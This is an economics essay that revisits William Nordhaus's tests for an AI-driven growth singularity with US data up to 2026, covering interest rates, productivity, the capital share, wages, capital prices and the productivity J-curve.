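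Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that developers should plan for the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, and cites Nordhaus as a leading example of the opposing view. It contrasts his work with studies that find very fast growth plausible, including one by Erdil and colleagues in which world output could grow by more than 30% a year in 2045. The paper states his conclusion, that growth will take 100 years or more to reach 20%, more firmly than he did. He extrapolated the 100 years from two trends and called his conclusion "tentative". His tests also concern the whole economy, and AI research could accelerate for some time before GDP did.

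### Interest rates as an earlier signal

National accounts describe the past, while bond prices depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, proposed using long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, to find out whether investors expect transformative AI. In the standard model of saving,

real interest rate = δ + γg + p

where δ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ is how strongly people prefer to spread their consumption evenly over time, and p is the yearly risk of extinction. People who expect to be much richer soon want to borrow now, and people who expect to die soon see little point in saving. Either belief pushes interest rates up. If γ is 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 20% a year adds 36 percentage points to the interest rate.

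Because real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Later that year, in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, they examined how to use market prices to forecast when such AI will arrive.

Nordhaus's remark that interest rates would fall to zero is wrong even in his own model, where they rise quickly. If people save 20% of income, machines improve by 10% a year, and a unit of capital initially produces 25% of its value each year, the return on capital before depreciation rises from 25% to 68% over ten years, while growth rises from 15% to 24%.

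Nordhaus also wrote that the economist Thomas Piketty's condition for growing inequality, a return on capital above the growth rate, "definitely will not hold". With the same numbers, it holds from the start, and the gap widens every year. Both slips may come from a passage by Keynes that Nordhaus quotes in the same part of the paper. Keynes was describing an economy in which capital becomes so plentiful that its return disappears, and as Nordhaus notes, that requires σ to be below 1.

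So far, interest rates have not behaved as Chow and colleagues would expect if investors foresaw a takeoff. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin discussed why rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth. In the July 2026 revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US government bonds around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner.

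In the standard model, investors would have responded to the average release by lowering their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction, by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd for good news about AI to lower expected growth. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, such as AI profits going to wealthy households that save much of their income, or faster growth making government debt safer. They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but that the data cannot show which explanation is right.

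The most serious challenge to the test comes from Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to almost zero, and the extra return investors receive for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. This may be because people who own few shares expect AI to hurt them and so will pay a high price for safe bonds. Safe interest rates could then fall to zero, as Nordhaus wrote, but for a reason his model does not contain, and the return on capital would still be high.

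Investment by technology firms gives a different signal from bond yields. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the $380 billion that the five largest US technology firms invested in 2025, which forecasters expected to roughly double in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter argue that spending on this scale implies expectations of high GDP growth, though with large uncertainty. That uncertainty may hold interest rates down, because people save more when they are less sure what they will be able to consume later.

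Low bond yields are therefore weak evidence that a takeoff is far away. The return on AI capital may be a better signal. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), an improvement in AI immediately raises that return by 0.37% when the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI (σ) is 1.5, and by 0.74% when it is 10. The return on other capital rises by 0.20% when σ is 1.5 and hardly at all when it is 10, so an average over all capital would hide much of the change.

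## The same tests on data up to 2026

Nordhaus hoped his tests would let economists keep "a running scoreboard" of whether growth was stagnating, steady or accelerating. He seems to have published no update after 2021, and nobody else appears to have repeated the full set. He died on October 30, 2026, at 85. In its obituary, summarized in MIT News' *William Nordhaus Dies; Nobel Winner Influenced Climate Policy*, the New York Times remembered him for his work on the economics of climate change.

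Newer data exist for most of the tests, mainly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The table leaves out consumer spending, which Nordhaus had stopped counting by 2017.

| Sign | Nordhaus's last reading | Newest reading | Difference in definition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | 1.0% a year, 2000–2014 | 0.8% in 2025 | Little or none | Negative |
| Productivity speeds up outside information technology | Sped up after 2000 in 14 of 34 industries and sectors | Fell in 70 of 86 manufacturing industries in 2023 | Manufacturing only, one year | Negative |
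| Capital share rises | Up 0.42 points a year since 2000 in nonfarm business | 47.2% in the second quarter of 2026, up 0.42 points a year since 2000 | Change between two dates, not a fitted trend | Positive |
| σ between capital and labor is above 1 | 1.08 without a trend, 0.66 with one | About 4.5 without a trend, 2000–2026 | Rough calculation, not a regression | Ambiguous |
| Wage growth rises | 1.5% a year in private business, 2000–2013 | About 1.2% a year, 2000 to mid-2026 | Nonfarm business, derived from other series | Negative |
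| Capital-output ratio rises ever faster | Fell 0.2% a year, 2000–2012 | Rose 0.1% in 2025 | Services of capital, not the value of the stock | Negative |
| Information capital's share rises | 10.1% in 2012 | Software investment grew 11.1% a year, 2019–2024 | Investment, not a share of the stock | Probably positive |
| Capital prices fall ever faster relative to wages | No lasting acceleration, 1960–2012 | Memory-chip prices rose in 2026 | A few products, not all capital | Negative |

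The verdicts are the same as Nordhaus's, although the capital share has now been rising for a quarter of a century.

### Productivity

Total factor productivity in private nonfarm business grew 0.8% in 2025, according to BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), down from the 1.5% BLS reports for 2024. The 2025 rate equals the 1987–2024 average in BLS's *Productivity, output, and inputs*. Growth rose from 0.6% a year in 2007–2019 to 0.9% in 2019–2024, but it had been 1.3% in 2000–2007, long before generative AI.

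Output per hour rose 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is faster than the 1.5% a year of 2007–2019 but slower than the 2.7% a year of 2000–2007.

Single quarters are a poor guide because US productivity growth varies widely between them. BLS (2026) put the annual rate at 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025. Quartz (2026) reported 0.3% for the first quarter of 2026, down from a first estimate of 0.8%. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported 3.6% for the third quarter.

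Output per hour can grow faster than total factor productivity when workers get more equipment or become more skilled. Output per hour grew 2.1% in 2025, according to BLS figures reported in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. Output grew 2.6%, so hours grew about 0.5%. Capital grew 2.7%, or 2.2% per hour, and the BLS figures imply a weight on capital of roughly 0.4. Of the growth in output per hour, more capital per hour therefore contributed about 0.9 percentage points, a more skilled workforce about 0.4, and total factor productivity the remaining 0.8.

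Even that 0.8 may not reflect better technology. When demand is strong, firms run their machines for longer and their staff work harder, so output rises faster than the measured inputs. The San Francisco Fed publishes a version of total factor productivity that removes this effect. *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (International Business Times, 2026) describes Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the recent gain in output per hour to investment and to heavier use of equipment and labor.

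Hours worked are also hard to count. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* points out that if official figures leave out unauthorized immigrants who are still working, hours will look too low and productivity too high. In March 2026, BLS lowered its estimates of hours in six consecutive quarters and left output unchanged. This was the main reason its estimate of productivity growth over the current business cycle rose from 2.0% to 2.2% a year.

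In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) judged AI's own contribution to be small and concluded that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June 2026. The clearest sign of an effect is in the information sector. Productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026).

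Nordhaus's test for hidden progress looks for faster growth in the industries that buy information technology, so a gain inside the information sector doesn't count. Manufacturing shows no such acceleration. Total factor productivity fell in 70 of its 86 industries in 2023, compared with 65 the year before. Weak demand probably explains much of this, since output fell in 64 of the industries and factories can't shed equipment as fast as they lose orders. But manufacturing output per hour was still growing at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026.

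### The capital share, σ and wages

Labor's share of income in nonfarm business fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to BLS's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, gives 63.9% for the first quarter of 2000, so the capital share has risen from 36.1% to 47.2%. That is 0.42 percentage points a year, the same as in Nordhaus's regression for this sector. His regression also includes a slight downward trend over the whole period, and subtracting it leaves 0.32. If the capital share continues to rise by 0.42 points a year, it will reach his 80% mark in about 2104, close to the date he gave a decade ago.

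The latest movement was much faster. Labor's share fell 0.9 points in three months, to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026. Four such quarters would match the first year of the fast takeoff in the previous section, when the capital share rises by more than 3.5 points, but in that example output also grows 12% a year. One quarter doesn't establish a trend, although the share probably fell again in the third quarter, because labor costs per unit of output fell while inflation remained a concern for the Federal Reserve.

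A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, has moved the same way. It was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 when workers received less than half. The remaining 50.4% can't be compared with the capital share of about 40% underlying Nordhaus's projection, because the two are defined differently.

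Housing cannot explain much of the change in labor's share in nonfarm business, since that sector leaves out owner-occupied homes. AI cannot explain most of it either. The long series in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows labor's share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, so the largest part of the fall since 2000 came before generative AI existed.

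We can use the model to estimate how much of the rise could come from machines replacing workers. Capital per hour of work has grown by roughly 80% since 2000, on BLS figures. If σ is 1.25, then by the share formula this growth should have raised the capital share from 36.1% to just under 39%, which accounts for less than 3 of the 11 percentage points. For capital per hour alone to explain all 11, σ would have to be about 4.5, far above the estimates that Nordhaus reviewed.

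Most of the rise in the capital share needs an explanation other than the model's, even if machines have improved more than the official capital figures show. With σ at 1.25, effective capital per hour would have to have risen about tenfold to explain the whole rise, but the official figures show a 1.8-fold increase. Unmeasured improvement would have to make up the difference, at about 6.5% a year. With a capital share of around 40%, that improvement would have appeared as about 2.6% a year of total factor productivity growth, whereas actual growth since 2000 has been about 0.9% a year.

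Market power is one possible explanation for the fall in labor's share. When a firm with few competitors raises its prices further above its costs, profits take a larger share of income even if the firm uses no more machines. Crosby notes that corporate profits rose 9% in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports a speech in which Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that AI could concentrate markets further and push labor's share down. Barr also saw "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, and some evidence that AI was adding jobs. AI may still have contributed to the latest fall without replacing anyone, if the building boom raised the profits of firms that supply data centers.

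The growth rate of hourly pay, adjusted for the prices of what businesses produce, equals the growth rate of output per hour plus the rate of change of labor's share. Since 2000, output per hour has grown a little under 2% a year and labor's share has shrunk by 0.7% a year, so pay has grown about 1.2% a year. In Nordhaus's simulation, labor's share also shrinks, but wages rise rapidly. In the second quarter of 2026, labor's share fell by 1.7%, so output per hour would have had to rise 1.7% in three months to keep real pay by this measure from falling. Output per hour rose just 2.1% over the whole year to the third quarter.

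### Computers and other capital

BLS publishes capital productivity, or output per unit of capital, which is the inverse of the capital-output ratio. By this measure the ratio rose 0.7% a year from 1990 to 2007, 0.3% a year from 2007 to 2019 and 0.1% a year from 2019 to 2024. It rose about 0.1% again in 2025, when capital grew 2.7% and output grew 2.6%.

Nordhaus found a falling ratio for some of the same years because he used the value of the capital stock. BLS instead weights each asset by what it has to earn in a year, which gives more influence to computers and software because they wear out quickly. Both measures fail the test, which requires the ratio to rise faster and faster.

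Despite the data-center boom, capital grew no faster in 2025 than in 2019–2024, and far more slowly than the 4.7% a year that the BLS figures imply for the 1990s. Data centers are still a small part of the total stock of buildings, vehicles and machines. The 2025 figure also predates the much larger investment that forecasters expected in 2026.

Information capital is probably growing as a share of total capital. Indeed Hiring Lab cites a BLS analysis in which software investment grew 11.1% a year between 2019 and 2024, much faster than any other type of asset. BLS treats this investment as a proxy for AI adoption, but the proxy is loose because the category also includes payroll systems and computer games, and half of the period came before ChatGPT.

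Rising chip prices make this test harder to interpret. Nordhaus measured information capital's share at current prices, so a shortage can raise the share even if firms add no computers. In his model, the share should rise because the quantity of computing that firms buy grows faster than its price falls. Carollo and colleagues found that prices had risen in the industries that supply data centers, including memory chip makers.

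Higher chip prices move the price test away from a singularity, and wages are not rising fast enough to offset them. Hourly pay rose at an annual rate of only about 2.9% in the third quarter of 2026, before inflation. However, higher chip prices are weak evidence about technology, because they can result from a shortage or from tariffs on imported equipment. The cost of a given computation may also keep falling as long as chips improve faster than their prices rise.

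Philip Jefferson, the vice chair of the Federal Reserve, attributed the difference to timing. He said that the AI buildout was raising demand and inflation now, while productivity gains might lower prices later, though he did not say when (Schneider 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

### Why productivity gains may arrive late

The productivity J-curve of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson is one possible explanation for such a delay. Suppose a company with 100 employees and sales of $10 million a year takes five people off their usual jobs to reorganize its work around AI. Sales fall to $9.5 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 5%. Statisticians would count a warehouse built by those five people as investment, and therefore as output, but they do not count a better way of working.

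Two years later the five people are back in their old jobs, and the new methods have raised sales to $11 million. Measured productivity has risen 16% from its low point, although the company is only 10% better off than when it started. On a chart, productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, tracing a J. Measured productivity understates the company's progress at first and overstates it later.

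Electricity is the usual precedent. According to the newsletter Faster, Please!, factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the central system of power transmission. In the 1920s they began to give each machine its own motor, which allowed lighter, single-story buildings with better layouts. The change was delayed partly because it did not pay to abandon old factories that still worked.

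In a talk about AI and the productivity slowdown, Syverson contrasted machines' rapid progress at recognizing images and speech with the disappointing productivity figures. Axios' *There is no productivity crisis, experts say* (2018) reports his view that new technologies usually take time to produce benefits, and says a group of economists expected productivity growth to return closer to its historical trend. Growth in output per hour has risen since then, from 1.5% a year in 2007–2019 to about 2.1%. This rise fits the forecast, but it also fits the explanations based on investment, demand and hours.

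The J-curve could hide the beginning of a takeoff, but not for long. Steady spending on unmeasured know-how lowers the level of measured output without changing its growth rate. To hide one percentage point of growth every year, the share of work going into such know-how must rise by about one point every year. If true growth were 10% and measured growth 2%, that share would have to rise by about eight points a year, and after five years about 40% of the economy's work would be going into know-how that statisticians don't count.

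### Fast progress in AI and slow change in the economy

AI has advanced far faster than any of these series. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. Models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year.

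Only about a quarter of US businesses use AI, though more than 60% do in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Carollo and colleagues add that most firms use it lightly or not at all. If AI had made a quarter of the economy 10% more productive over four years, total output would have risen by 2.5%, or about 0.6% a year. That gain would matter a great deal to living standards, but it is smaller than the ordinary year-to-year swings in productivity. If most users have gained less than 10%, the effect would be very hard to detect.

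Some of AI's greatest achievements also count for little in national accounts. Nobody buys a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it adds almost nothing to GDP beyond the cost of producing it. Statisticians likewise value a company's in-house research mainly by what the company spends on it. If AI lets a laboratory make the same discovery for half the money, measured investment in research falls.

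Nordhaus used airline pilots to illustrate the difference between helping workers and replacing them. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite. A programmer who hands a day's work to an AI agent and then checks the result is like the single remaining pilot. The programmer gets more done, but the number of programmers still limits total output.

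Finally, AI computing is growing from a very small base. Its capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, or 92% with continuous compounding, but if AI chips earn 0.3% of national income, they add only 0.3% of that rate to overall growth, which is less than 0.3 percentage points. If their share of income tripled each year while capacity kept growing at the same pace, after two years they would earn 2.7% of national income and add about 2.5 points, almost doubling 2025's output growth of 2.6%. Much of that contribution would first appear as growth in capital rather than in total factor productivity.
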